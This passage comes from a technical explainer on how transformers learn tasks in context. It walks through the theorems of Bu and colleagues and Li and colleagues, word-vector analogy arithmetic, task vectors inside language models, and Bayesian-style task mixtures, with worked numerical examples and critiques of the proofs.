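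Suppose both features have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. In two dimensions, they can be written as $\mu^+ = (8.66,\ 5)$ and $\mu^- = (8.66,\ -5)$. Then $a = (8.66,\ 0)$ and $b = (0,\ 5)$. Their squared lengths are 75 and 25, so three quarters of each word's squared length comes from $a$, which identifies only the task the word belongs to.

The label features split in the same way, into a shared part $c_k$ and a distinguishing part $d_k$, with $q_k^+ = c_k + d_k$ and $q_k^- = c_k - d_k$.

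### An error that falls exponentially

The transformer resembles Li and colleagues', again with $m$ ReLU neurons in its MLP. Bu and colleagues simplify it by applying the query and key matrices only to the words and having the value matrix pass on the labels unchanged. Each neuron also has a fixed output weight with a random sign. Training changes only $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the MLP's first matrix, $W_O$. The query and key matrices start as $\sigma_0$ times the identity matrix, while the entries of $W_O$ start as random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_1$.

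The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared trainable weights. The penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit. The learning rate at step $t$ is $2/(\lambda(t_0+t))$, so the steps get smaller during training.

Theorem 2 concerns the *0-1 error*, the probability that the output has the wrong sign. Under conditions on the noise, the initial weights and the sizes of the network and the data, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, and for any number of steps $T$ above a threshold $\hat T$,

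$$
\text{error} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\,\frac{c\,\tau^2\, m\,\lambda^2\,(t_0+T)}{K_1 v^2\big((L-1)u^2+1\big)}\right).
$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and $\tau$ is how far the weights can be from their average without causing a mistake. The threshold $\hat T$ does not depend on the target error.

Training for a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is therefore enough to get the error below $\epsilon$. The batch size can stay fixed, so the number of training prompts grows at the same rate. Li and colleagues' theorem instead requires the batch size to grow as $\epsilon^{-2}$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% doubles $\log(1/\epsilon)$ but multiplies $\epsilon^{-2}$ by 10,000.

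Bu and colleagues call this comparison informal because the two models differ. Another difference is that Li and colleagues bound the hinge loss, whereas Bu and colleagues bound the 0-1 error, which does not depend on the size of the output.

A fast rate doesn't guarantee a short training run either. The required number of steps contains the factor $1/\tau^2$, and $\tau$ is less than $3\sigma_1$. The theorem requires a small $\sigma_1$, but making $\sigma_1$ ten times smaller can make the guaranteed training time at least 100 times longer. The bound on training time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, even though longer prompts give the model more information.

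For the error to vanish, every test prompt must also have at least one demonstration with the query's label. Otherwise, as in Li and colleagues' model, attention has no correct label to copy, so no choice of weights could reliably get the prompt right. With four demonstrations and random labels, one prompt in 16 lacks such a demonstration. Bu and colleagues state the condition explicitly in their result on shifted data.

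### How the proof works

The proof first splits the weights into simple parts. The vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$, the irrelevant features and the remaining directions together form a set of perpendicular axes. Averaged over the random batches, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stay equal to each other and only stretch or shrink a vector along each axis. Let $p_a$ be the factor by which they multiply $a_k$, and $p_b$ the factor by which they multiply $b_k$. Leaving out noise and extra features, the scores of the demonstrations are then

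$$
p_a^2\|a_k\|^2 + p_b^2\|b_k\|^2 \ \text{ (same label as the query)}, \qquad
p_a^2\|a_k\|^2 - p_b^2\|b_k\|^2 \ \text{ (opposite label)}.
$$

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the term with $p_a$ cancels. If half the demonstrations have each label, the share of attention on those with the query's label is

$$
s = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2p_b^2\|b_k\|^2\big)} .
$$

The attention layer passes on $c_k + e(2s-1)\,d_k$, where $e = \pm1$ is the query's correct sign. The MLP has to determine $e$ from this vector.

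The next step is to show that the average weights classify every query correctly after $\hat T$ steps. The MLP's random initial weights may favour the wrong sign, in which case training temporarily lowers $s$. But $s$ stays above one half because $p_b$ remains positive, so the signal $e(2s-1)$ always points in the right direction and gradually corrects the MLP's weights. After that, greater attention to the right label gives the MLP a clearer signal, and a better MLP increases the gradient that raises $p_b$.

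This part of the argument uses the average gradient evaluated at the average weights. In a non-linear model, this generally differs from averaging the gradient over all the weights that training might have reached, so the step is an approximation. It works best when the weights stay close across different training runs.

Finally, the proof has to show that an actual run of stochastic gradient descent ends up near the average final weights. Suppose we learn the contents of the batches one at a time and, after each one, update our expectation of the final weights. These updates form a *martingale difference sequence*, meaning each update is zero on average, given the batches already seen. Their sum is the gap between the actual final weights and their average.

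Sums of this kind rarely get large if each term is small. If $D_t$ is the update after batch $t$, and the largest possible values of $\|D_t\|^2$ add up to at most $c_T^2$, then

$$
\mathbb{P}\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_t D_t\big\| \ge \tau\Big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2c_T^2}\right).
$$

To bound each $D_t$, the proof asks how much the final weights would change if we replaced one batch with another. The shrinking learning rate and the penalty on large weights keep this change small, and $c_T^2$ falls roughly as $1/(t_0+T)$. The probability of straying further than $\tau$ therefore falls exponentially with $T$. A run that stays within $\tau$ makes no mistakes, so this probability also limits the error averaged over training runs. (A bound on the loss itself would not follow so easily, because the loss keeps changing even when the predicted sign does not.)

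### Attention learns the label but not the task

Lemma 4 describes the weights at the end of training. In terms of the two factors, which both start at $\sigma_0$, it gives

$$
p_a = O(\sigma_0), \qquad
p_b = \Theta\!\left(\frac1u\sqrt{\log\!\Big(\frac{u^2}{\lambda K_1}\log\frac{v^2}{m\lambda K_1}\Big)}\right).
$$

The factor for the task direction never grows beyond its initial order of magnitude, while the factor for the within-task direction grows until the penalty stops it.

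This is because the gradient of softmax attention depends on differences between demonstrations. All demonstrations in a prompt contain the same $a_k$, so subtracting one from another leaves $2b_k$, $-2b_k$ or nothing, apart from noise and extra features. On average, only the penalty changes $p_a$, multiplying it by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The factors for the irrelevant features shrink at the same rate, so training the attention weights does not separate the task direction from the irrelevant ones.

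The table shows how this affects the scores in the two-dimensional example, with $\|a\|^2 = 75$, $\|b\|^2 = 25$, and equal numbers of demonstrations for each label.

| $p_a$ | $p_b$ | Score, same label | Score, opposite label | Attention on the query's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 99% |

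Tripling $p_a$ raises both scores by 6 and doesn't change the attention, while tripling $p_b$ puts nearly all the attention on demonstrations with the query's label.

The demonstrations in the prompt determine which meaning of a word the model uses, so attention doesn't need to identify the task first. Suppose the query is "Ferrari" and the prompt is about country of origin. Every demonstration has a feature for Italian or German, but few have a feature for what kind of thing they are. The Italian part of "Ferrari" raises the scores of the Italian demonstrations, while the car part has little to match.

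This works less well if many demonstrations share a second concept with the query. The theorem requires $K$ to be a large multiple of $K_1$, which makes such cases rare in training. The cancellation of $a_k$ also depends on every demonstration belonging to the same task. If a prompt mixed several tasks, differences between demonstrations would also contain task directions, and training might then increase $p_a$.

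### The simulation

Bu and colleagues trained the model on prompts with $L = 4$ demonstrations and two concepts. Words and labels had 1,000 dimensions, all features had length 10, and the cosine within each concept was 0.5, as in the example above. There were 104 features, and the noise was about 3% as long as a feature. The MLP had 50 neurons. Training ran for 100 epochs with batches of 16 prompts. An epoch in their algorithm is a single update, so training used 1,600 prompts in total.

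They report that the error converged quickly and that the coefficients evolved as Lemma 4 predicts. With their learning rate, the penalty should have reduced $p_a$ by only about 2% over the whole run, so $p_a$ had little time to change.

The simulation is a limited test, however. Its data come from the word model itself, and only about 2% of the words have a feature from the other concept, so it is weak evidence about words with several relevant meanings. It also falls outside the theorem's conditions, one of which requires $\sigma_1$ to be at most $1/(Cm^{3/2}v)$ for some large constant $C$. For this network, that bound is less than 0.0003 even with $C = 1$, but the simulation used 0.01. The simulation therefore suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on such small initial weights, but it cannot confirm the rate the theorem gives for them.

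### Copying a label and inferring a task

The attention layer's output, $c_k + e(2s-1)d_k$, contains information about the task. The shared part $c_k$ has coefficient 1, even without training, because every demonstration's label contains it and the attention weights add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly over equal numbers of both labels, the distinguishing parts would cancel and leave $c_k$, which represents only the task. Training moves the output away from this vector and towards $q_k^+$ or $q_k^-$, the label of a particular query.

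Concentrating attention on the most similar example is the right thing to learn when the answer already appears in the prompt, but "Beijing" doesn't appear in "Japan Tokyo France Paris China". If attention concentrated on the country most similar to China, the model would perhaps pick Japan and output "Tokyo". To output "Beijing", it has to use the fact that Tokyo and Paris are both capitals, without the information specific to each city.

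Suppose that each capital's vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and that the individual parts are at right angles to each other. With equal attention on two demonstrations, the output contains the shared part at full strength and each individual part at half strength. With ten demonstrations, each individual part has a tenth of its original strength. So spreading attention over the demonstrations helps isolate this task, whereas concentrating it on the best match restores much of one city's individual part.

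Even a perfect vector for "capital" would not be enough, because it contains no information about China. The 2024 model, like Li and colleagues', has no residual stream to carry the query past the attention layer. In 2025, Bu and colleagues took up the problem of inferring a task from a few pairs and applying it to a new query. This problem requires a second route for the query to reach the output.

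## Adding a task vector to the query: the model of factual recall

The residual stream provides the second route. If attention extracts a task vector from the demonstrations, the model can simply add it to the query's embedding:

$$
\text{answer} \;\approx\; \text{task vector} + \text{query embedding}.
$$

Adding a task vector to the query is *vector arithmetic*. For example, adding a vector for "capital of" to the embedding of China should give a vector close to the embedding of Beijing, and adding it to the embedding of France should give one close to that of Paris.

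### Word analogies

The idea predates transformers. Word2Vec gives every word a single fixed vector. One version learns these vectors by predicting the words around each word in a large body of text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that differences between the vectors capture relations between the words. For example, Paris − France + Italy gives a vector close to Rome. Here "Paris − France" acts as the task vector and Italy is the query.

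The researchers tested this on 19,544 analogy questions of 14 types, including capitals, currencies, opposites and past tenses. An answer counted as correct only if the closest word was exactly the expected word. Their best model got 65.6% right. Averaging the differences from ten word pairs, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points, much as extra demonstrations can make a task clearer.

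These scores may be misleading because the search for the closest word excluded the words in the question. Without this rule, the closest word to Paris − France + Italy might be Italy. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that success on plurals may show only that a plural lies close to its singular, not that all plurals differ from their singulars by the same vector. Reversing an analogy also changed the accuracy substantially, even though the difference vector changed only in sign.

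*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) separates two properties that the standard analogy test mixes together. Each country's vector can be written as $n + v_i$ and its capital's as $c + u_i$, where $n$ is the average country vector and $c$ the average capital vector. Adding the difference $c - n$ to country $i$ gives $c + v_i$, which is capital-like but is close to the *right* capital only if $v_i$ resembles $u_i$. So the analogy works only if there is a shared direction from countries to capitals and each country differs from other countries in the same way as its capital differs from other capitals. Despite the flaws of the standard test, the paper finds that several popular sets of word vectors do encode such regularities.

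### The same addition inside language models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that language models sometimes use this kind of addition to recall what they learned in training. They studied models from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The tasks were naming capital cities, capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense.

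Merullo and colleagues followed the computation by converting the residual stream into a word prediction after each layer. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the top prediction in the middle layers was "Poland". In a later layer, the MLP added a vector to the residual stream and the prediction changed to "Warsaw".

They then tested that vector on a prompt unrelated to the original task. While GPT-2 Medium was completing a repeated list of unrelated words, they replaced the outputs of late MLPs with the saved vector. The model would ordinarily copy the next word of the list, and nothing in the prompt hinted at the original task. With the saved vector, the model could carry out that task on a word from the list, so one vector can apply the same function to different words.

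Merullo and colleagues did not find this mechanism for many-to-one or many-to-many relations, and their results for noun plurals were mostly negative. They also found that the mechanism was specific to recalling knowledge from training, rather than retrieving an answer already in the prompt.

Simple algebra explains part of this. If two inputs have the same answer, then $x_1 + a = y$ and $x_2 + a = y$, which forces $x_1 = x_2$, so an exact fixed offset can't send different words to one answer. Opposites fail for another reason, which Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) describe in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. The same vector would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back again. That requires $a = -a$, so $a$ must be zero.

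Even where a fixed offset is plausible, other information in a model's vector for a word, such as its spelling and grammar, can obscure it. Feucht and colleagues took 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words and added up the matrices that these heads apply to their input. Applying the combined matrix to the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b raised the accuracy of sums like Athens − Greece + China from 47% to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic was then about as accurate as the model itself with five demonstrations.

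### Words and answers as sums of directions

The 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues turns this picture into a model that they can analyse. There are $K$ tasks, each with a task direction $a_k$ and a within-task direction $b_k$. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Ignoring noise and extra meanings, a word $x$ and its answer $y$ are

$$
x = 0.1\,a_k + s\,b_k, \qquad y = a_k + s\,b_k, \qquad s = \pm 1 .
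$$

For the task of naming capitals, we could write China as $0.1a + b$ and Beijing as $a + b$. Japan is then $0.1a - b$ and Tokyo $a - b$. The sign of the $b$ component identifies the country, and the size of the $a$ component distinguishes a country from a capital.

Each task has only two such words and two answers. A third country, such as France, would have to share its sign with China or Japan, and only noise or extra meanings could distinguish the two countries that share a sign. The example "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" therefore illustrates the kind of task better than the exact data.

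In Bu and colleagues' 2024 model, a label and its word had separate features, so adding a task vector to the word would not have produced the label. Here, a word and its answer contain the same $s\,b_k$ and always differ by $0.9a_k$. Adding the task direction to the word gives $1.1a_k + s\,b_k$, which is nearly the answer.

Bu and colleagues motivate this geometry with plots of GPT-2 Medium's vectors for two tasks, naming capitals and matching symbolic creatures with their countries of origin. In both plots, the word's vector plus the task vector lies close to the answer's vector, and the word's vector has only a small component along the task vector. But the plots are projections onto two or three dimensions, so they can't show how well the vectors match in the other dimensions.

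To represent words with several meanings, the full model adds together several concepts and some noise:

$$
x = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{X}} \big(0.1\,a_k + s_k\,b_k\big) + \xi .
$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ always contains the prompt's task, and it contains each other concept with probability $1/K$, much as in the 2024 model. The demonstration answers have the same form, with $a_k$ in place of $0.1a_k$ and their own random extra concepts. The answer the model must predict contains only the task's concept and no noise.

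The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. Its length is about $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, but its component along any one direction is typically only about $\sigma_p$. In Bu and colleagues' simulations, $\sigma_p = 0.01$ and $d = 3{,}000$, so the noise is about 0.55 times as long as a concept direction but typically changes a vector's component along any such direction by only about 0.01.

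### Three kinds of data

The model can see tasks in three formats. In each, the last token before the answer is the query word.

| Data type | Example | Answer | What comes before the query word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-label prompt | Japan Tokyo France Paris China | Beijing | Words and their answers |
| Question-answer sentence | What is the capital of China | Beijing | Filler tokens and a token naming the task |
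| Prompt built of question-answer sentences | What is the capital of Japan Tokyo What is the capital of China | Beijing | Complete questions with answers, then the start of the last question |

A *word-label prompt* with $J$ demonstrations has $2J+1$ tokens, and the model has to infer the task from the pairs. This can be difficult if the words have several meanings. After "Japan Sakura China", both "Panda" and "Peony" are reasonable, depending on whether the task is to name a national symbol or a national flower.

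In a *question-answer sentence*, $M$ tokens come before the query word. One of them, at a random position, names the task. The rest are fillers such as "what" and "the", chosen at random from $K'$ common tokens. Each filler has its own direction, at right angles to every $a_k$ and $b_k$. The embedding of the task token is $a_k$ plus noise, so the sentence contains the vector the model needs to add. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, since Merullo and colleagues' vector for capitals does not exactly match a language model's representation of the word "capital".

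The third format uses question-answer sentences as demonstrations. Each question names the task, but the earlier questions also contain words and answers with their own $b_k$ components. By Bu and colleagues' main theorem, training on question-answer sentences leads gradient descent to a clean task vector, nearly free of such components, and to an arbitrarily small error on word-label prompts. Training on prompts leaves a constant error.

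### The transformer and its dictionary

Let $T_1, \dots, T_L$ be the tokens up to and including the query word $T_L$. The transformer has one attention head, which computes

$$
h_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \alpha_l\, W_V T_l ,
$$

where the softmax weights $\alpha_l$ depend on the query word as before. The sum stops at $L-1$, so the query affects where attention goes but does not contribute its own content to $h_0$. In a question-answer sentence, this means that attention can draw only on the fillers and the task token. The model then scales $h_0$ to length 1 and adds the query:

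$$
h = \frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|} + T_L .
$$

Words and answers enter as ordinary tokens in one sequence, whereas the earlier models stacked each label under its word. Training changes $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which all start from small random values. Bu and colleagues call $W_V$ the MLP, but it is a single matrix without a ReLU. The model also differs from Merullo and colleagues' findings in that attention supplies the task vector, whereas in GPT-2 Medium an MLP adds it after earlier layers have brought the query's representation to the last position.

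To choose an answer, the model compares $h$ with a fixed dictionary of $7K + K'$ vectors, each scaled to length 1. Every task contributes seven entries:

- the two answers, $a_k + b_k$ and $a_k - b_k$
- the two words, $0.1a_k + b_k$ and $0.1a_k - b_k$
- the two within-task directions, $b_k$ and $-b_k$
- the task direction, $a_k$

The $K'$ fillers make up the rest. The score of an entry is its inner product with $h$. Training uses the cross-entropy loss. At test time, the model's answer is the entry with the highest score.

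The dictionary contains the query word, so the model can't rely on the rule that helped Word2Vec. Scaling the entries to equal length also prevents the model from choosing an answer just because its vector, $a_k \pm b_k$, is longer than the others. However, the dictionary contains only clean entries with a single concept each, while the words in a prompt may have several. Bu and colleagues restricted the entries this way to avoid specifying how all the meanings of a word correspond to those of its answer.

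### A worked example without noise

The following calculation is not in Bu and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from their definitions. Suppose the query is China, $0.1a + b$, and attention has produced a perfect task vector, $a$. The output is then

$$
h = a + (0.1a + b) = 1.1a + b .
$$

The answer, Beijing, has the dictionary entry $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, so its score is $(1.1 + 1)/\sqrt2 \approx 1.49$. The table gives the scores of all seven entries for this task, along with the scores they would get if the model passed on the query alone.

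| Dictionary entry | Score with the task vector | Score of the query alone |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, $a + b$ | **1.49** | 0.78 |
| China, $0.1a + b$ | 1.10 | **1.005** |
| Task direction, $a$ | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Within-task direction, $b$ | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Tokyo, $a - b$ | 0.07 | −0.64 |
| Japan, $0.1a - b$ | −0.89 | −0.99 |
| Opposite direction, $-b$ | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Entries for other tasks and for fillers score zero. The model outputs "Beijing" only when the query and the task vector are added together. The query alone would make it repeat "China", and the task vector alone would make it output $a$, something like the word "capital".

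The normalisation keeps the two parts in balance. If the task vector had length $r$ instead of 1, the output would be $(r + 0.1)a + b$, and the model would answer Beijing only for $r$ between about 0.37 and 2.31. Below this range it would repeat the query word, and above it, it would output the task direction. With the length fixed at 1, $W_V$ only has to learn the right direction, not the right length.

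The calculation also works if China has a second meaning. Let $a_1, b_1$ belong to capitals and $a_2, b_2$ to national symbols, so that

$$
\text{China} = 0.1a_1 + b_1 + 0.1a_2 + b_2 .
$$

If we add $a_1$, "Beijing" scores 1.49 as before and "Panda", which is $a_2 + b_2$, scores 0.78. If we add $a_2$ instead, the two scores swap. The query contains the $b$ components of both possible answers, and the task vector determines which answer scores higher.

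The correct answer can rank first and still have a low probability. Bu and colleagues' simulations use $K = 2$ tasks and $K' = 100$ fillers, for a total of 114 dictionary entries. With the scores above, softmax gives Beijing a probability of only about 3.6%, because 107 entries with a score of zero share most of the rest. Training can't raise this much, since both the attention output and the dictionary entries have a fixed length. The 0-1 error depends only on which entry ranks first, so it is a more useful measure of success here than the loss.

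### Where the facts are

The embeddings in this calculation already contain the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, so the weights do not have to store it. China and Beijing share $+b$, Japan and Tokyo share $-b$, and every answer lies at the same offset from its word. In terms of Fournier and colleagues' distinction, the individual parts $v_i$ and $u_i$ match perfectly by assumption, so training only has to supply the common direction $a_k$.

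This lets the model answer queries about new pairs. If a new country has the embedding $0.1a + b'$ and its capital $a + b'$, where $b'$ is a new direction, the same task vector connects them even though no training sentence mentioned either. If the capital's embedding contained some unrelated direction instead of $b'$, no single vector would lead from every country to its capital. The model would then need to store that country's capital separately in its weights, as it would for any relation without a regular offset.

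## What the theorems guarantee for new and mixed tasks

Li and colleagues have a result about tasks that did not appear in the training data, and so do both papers by Bu and colleagues. In all three, an "unseen task" is a recombination of directions that the model has already learned. None of the results covers a task whose direction is not a weighted sum of the learned ones.

The results differ in what may change at test time. Two of them use *conic combinations*, which are sums of vectors with non-negative coefficients.

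| Result | New tasks | New items and labels | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Theorem 3.4 | Linear combinations of old patterns, with coefficients that sum to at least 1 | Same two labels | Enough demonstrations with the query's pattern |
| Bu and colleagues (2024), Proposition 1 | Conic combinations of old task directions | Conic combinations of old within-task and label directions | Any length, with at least one demonstration of the query's label |
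| Bu and colleagues (2025), Proposition 3.4 | Conic combinations of old task directions | Any within-task directions at right angles to the rest, including wholly new ones | Any length, with few unrelated meanings |

### Mixing old patterns

Theorem 3.4 of Li and colleagues replaces the relevant patterns in their model, such as the topics of news reports, with new patterns of the form

$$
\mu' = \sum_{i=1}^{M_1} k_i\,\mu_i, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{M_1} k_i \ge 1 .
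$$

Some coefficients may be negative. The new patterns must have the same length as the old ones and be orthogonal to each other, and new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of old irrelevant ones. Under the same training conditions, the expected hinge loss on the new tasks is again $O(\epsilon)$.

The structure of the trained weights suggests why the sum $S$ matters. Suppose training has scaled up all the relevant patterns equally. The attention score between two inputs with the pattern $\mu'$ is then proportional to $\sum k_i^2$, which equals 1 because $\mu'$ is as long as the old patterns. Attention therefore favors the matching demonstrations whatever the signs of the coefficients. The signs do affect the MLP, because its large neurons respond to the average of the old patterns, and the inner product of $\mu'$ with this average is $S$ times that of an old pattern.

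For example, suppose an old pattern contributes 0.4 to the neurons that should be active when the label is $+1$, and the label contributes 0.6. The output is then 1.0, just enough for zero hinge loss. A new pattern contributes $0.4S$ instead.

| Query's pattern | $S$ | Does attention find the matches? | Output | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1$ (old) | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | Yes | 1.17 | 0 |
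| $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $-\mu_1$ | −1 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $\nu_1$ (irrelevant in training) | 0 | No | Near 0, with either sign | About 1 |

Only negative coefficients can make the sum too small, because non-negative coefficients whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1.

The task in the last row lies outside the learned span. It depends on $\nu_1$, which the trained attention layer ignores, so attention is roughly even and the labels nearly cancel. In this model the relevant and irrelevant patterns together span the whole input space, so any direction outside the span of the relevant patterns has a component along the irrelevant ones, which attention ignores.

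Li and colleagues tested the condition on a small GPT-2 with three layers and two heads, which they trained on 24 of the 30 tasks that six patterns allow. At test time they used three new patterns. One was $0.3(\mu_1-\mu_2)+a\mu_5+b\mu_6$, whose coefficients sum to $a+b$. They varied $a$ and $b$ while keeping the pattern's length fixed. The classification error stayed below 0.01 when the sum was at least 1 and rose when it was smaller. In the example above, a small sum weakens the output without changing its sign, but in GPT-2 it also caused wrong answers.

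The theorem proves only that the condition is sufficient. The paper presents the experiment as evidence that it is also necessary, but the experiment varied just one pattern.

### Recombining concepts and labels

In Bu and colleagues' 2024 model, words have features $a_k \pm b_k$ and labels have features $c_k \pm d_k$. Proposition 1 allows new versions of all four vectors, as long as each is a conic combination of old vectors of the same kind. For example, a new task could use $b_1+b_2$ to distinguish its words and $d_1+d_2$ to distinguish its labels. Prompts may also share more than one concept, and some concepts may be more common than others.

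Non-negative coefficients prevent the labels from contradicting each other. After training, $d_1$ and $d_2$ each push the MLP's output toward a positive label. Their contributions add up for $d_1+d_2$ but cancel for $d_1-d_2$, and $-d_1$ would produce a negative label.

The proposition also requires the new $b$ to be at least as long as the new $a$, and likewise for $d$ and $c$. Oddly, the original training features don't meet this condition, since $a_k$ is always longer than $b_k$ in the word model. (The main theorem covers those features separately.)

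Bu and colleagues trained their model on prompts with four demonstrations and report that it tolerated three changes to the test data. They used prompts with two or five demonstrations, drew 80% of the data from one concept and 20% from the other, and swapped the within-task directions so that the words became $a_1 \pm b_2$ and $a_2 \pm b_1$.

The swap is an easy test, however. The task directions cancel out of the attention weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ have the same length. If training has stretched them equally, swapping them leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The proposition also doesn't cover the swapped words, because their $b$ has length 5 and their $a$ has length 8.66.

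### New words for a learned task

The 2025 model can go further with new words because it adds a task vector to the query instead of copying a label. Proposition 3.4 of Bu and colleagues concerns a model trained on question-answer sentences. In their analysis, this training makes the value matrix $W_V$ amplify almost only the task directions $a_k$.

This is why the model can handle the new country and capital described earlier, even though their shared within-task direction never occurred in training. In the 2024 model, attention has to match the query's $b$ to a demonstration's $b$, so that model would fail on a completely new $b$.

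The guarantee for new tasks is much narrower, because the new task directions must be at right angles to each other as well as being conic combinations of the old ones. If two of them both contained $a_1$, their inner product would be positive, so each new task must combine a group of old tasks that it shares with no other new task. If there are as many new tasks as old ones, they must be the same tasks.

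If $W_V$ amplifies $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally, it preserves the merged direction $a^\star = (a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$, and the model can answer just as it does for China and Beijing. $W_V$ does not amplify a direction $a'$ at right angles to all the learned ones. It turns $a'$ into a small random vector left over from initialisation, which normalisation then scales up to length 1. In 3,000 dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along any particular direction, so the output is effectively the query plus noise, and the model would probably repeat the query word.

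Bu and colleagues omit the proof of this proposition, saying only that it follows the proofs of their main results, and their simulations don't test it. The proposition may also need another condition. As written, it allows the within-task direction $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$, which is at right angles to $a^\star$. $W_V$ would amplify this direction too, so information about individual words could leak into the task vector.

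### Prompts that fit several tasks

Some prompts, like "Japan Sakura China", fit more than one task. Proposition 3.4 also covers prompts with up to three shared tasks. For these, Bu and colleagues expect the attention output to be a weighted mixture of task vectors,

$$
h_0 \approx \sum_k w_k\, a_k, \qquad w_k > 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 ,
$$

where the sum runs over the tasks that fit the prompt. (After normalisation, this can hold only up to scale.)

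The limit of three tasks probably comes from the proof of the main result, which requires the normalised attention output to have a component of more than 0.5 along the right task direction. An equal mixture of $n$ task vectors has a component of $1/\sqrt n$ along each, which is 0.58 for three tasks but exactly 0.5 for four.

Another condition requires the total number of concepts across all the words to be small compared with the number of demonstrations. This cannot be meant literally, because every word has at least one concept. Presumably only concepts outside the shared tasks count.

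Bu and colleagues liken the mixture to *Bayesian model averaging*. A Bayesian who is unsure of the task averages the predictions for each possible task, weighting each by the probability of that task given the prompt. They say only that the model "would likely" form such a mixture, and they don't prove that the weights $w_k$ match the Bayesian probabilities.

Adding task vectors is also different from averaging predictions. Suppose the query "China" could call for its capital, Beijing, or its national symbol, Panda, and the mixture is 70% capitals and 30% symbols. Bayesian averaging would favour Beijing over Panda by 2.3 to 1. With Bu and colleagues' embeddings, the two answers score 1.43 and 1.06, which softmax converts to odds of about 1.4 to 1. Even with no weight on symbols, the odds would be only 2 to 1, because the task vector has a fixed length.

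The mixture also accumulates evidence differently from a Bayesian who assumes that all the demonstrations follow the same task. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations fit two tasks and the tenth fits only one of them. The Bayesian would rule out the other task, but the mixture would still give it a weight of 9/19, or 47%, if attention were spread evenly over the ten answers.

### Mixtures in trained transformers

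Trained transformers can nevertheless form mixtures that follow Bayesian probabilities closely. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences for which they could calculate these probabilities exactly. In one experiment, each task was a biased six-sided die, and the model had to predict the next roll. The others used linear regression and Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous token.

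The researchers defined a task vector as the average hidden state after a long sequence from one task, minus the average over all tasks. With three tasks, the vectors form the corners of a triangle. They fitted each hidden state with a mixture of the three vectors, after allowing for its position and the current token. The fit explained nearly all the variation in most layers, but only 52–60% in the last two layers of the Markov model. The mixture weights closely tracked each task's probability given the sequence so far.

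Yan and colleagues then replaced the mixture inside the model with a random one and compared the model's output with the output predicted from the new mixture. The replacement reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Assigning the corners to the wrong tasks didn't work, which suggests that each corner represents a particular task.

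These results support the Bayesian interpretation for familiar tasks, but they come from networks with 6 or 16 layers rather than one. The accompanying theorem is only a construction, in which two more transformer blocks turn such a mixture into a Bayesian prediction.

New tasks may need more than a mixture. A triangle spans only two dimensions, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary along five. Another theorem by Yan and colleagues gives a lower bound on how far hidden states move from the task-vector subspace when predictions for new tasks vary along many more dimensions than that subspace has. The theorem assumes that predictions are accurate and change smoothly with the hidden state. It does not imply that the hidden states must be at right angles to the task vectors.

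In an experiment, the researchers gave three main tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of rare tasks. With few rare tasks, the model treated new tasks much like mixtures of familiar ones. With many, it learned to infer new tasks from statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of the die came up, and its hidden states for new tasks were nearly at right angles to the three main task vectors.

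They also searched outside the task-vector subspace for a small set of directions that mattered for the rare tasks. Suppressing either subspace mainly harmed one kind of task. The table gives the damage as a percentage of what the model had gained from context, so 100% means the model lost that entire gain.

| Data | Task-vector subspace: main tasks | Task-vector subspace: new tasks | Other subspace: main tasks | Other subspace: new tasks |
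|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions outside the task-vector subspace reduced performance by at most 3%. So mixtures of the main task vectors cannot explain how these models handled new tasks. The new tasks might still be recombinations of directions learned from the rare tasks, though, because they are orthogonal only to the three main task vectors.

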